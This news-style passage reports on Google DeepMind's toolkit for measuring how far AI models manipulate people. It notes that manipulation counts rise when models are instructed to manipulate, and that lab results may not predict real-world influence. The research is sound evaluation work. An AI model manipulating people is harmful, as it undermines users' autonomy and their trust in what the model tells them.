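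King says that Google DeepMind's evaluations of its models build on this work, and describes the method as the first "empirically validated toolkit" for measuring this kind of manipulation "in the real world". According to the same announcement, behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The experiments show that the count rises when researchers tell a model to manipulate people, but not that a model with a lower count changes fewer minds. A company therefore shouldn't offer a low count as evidence that its chatbot has little influence.
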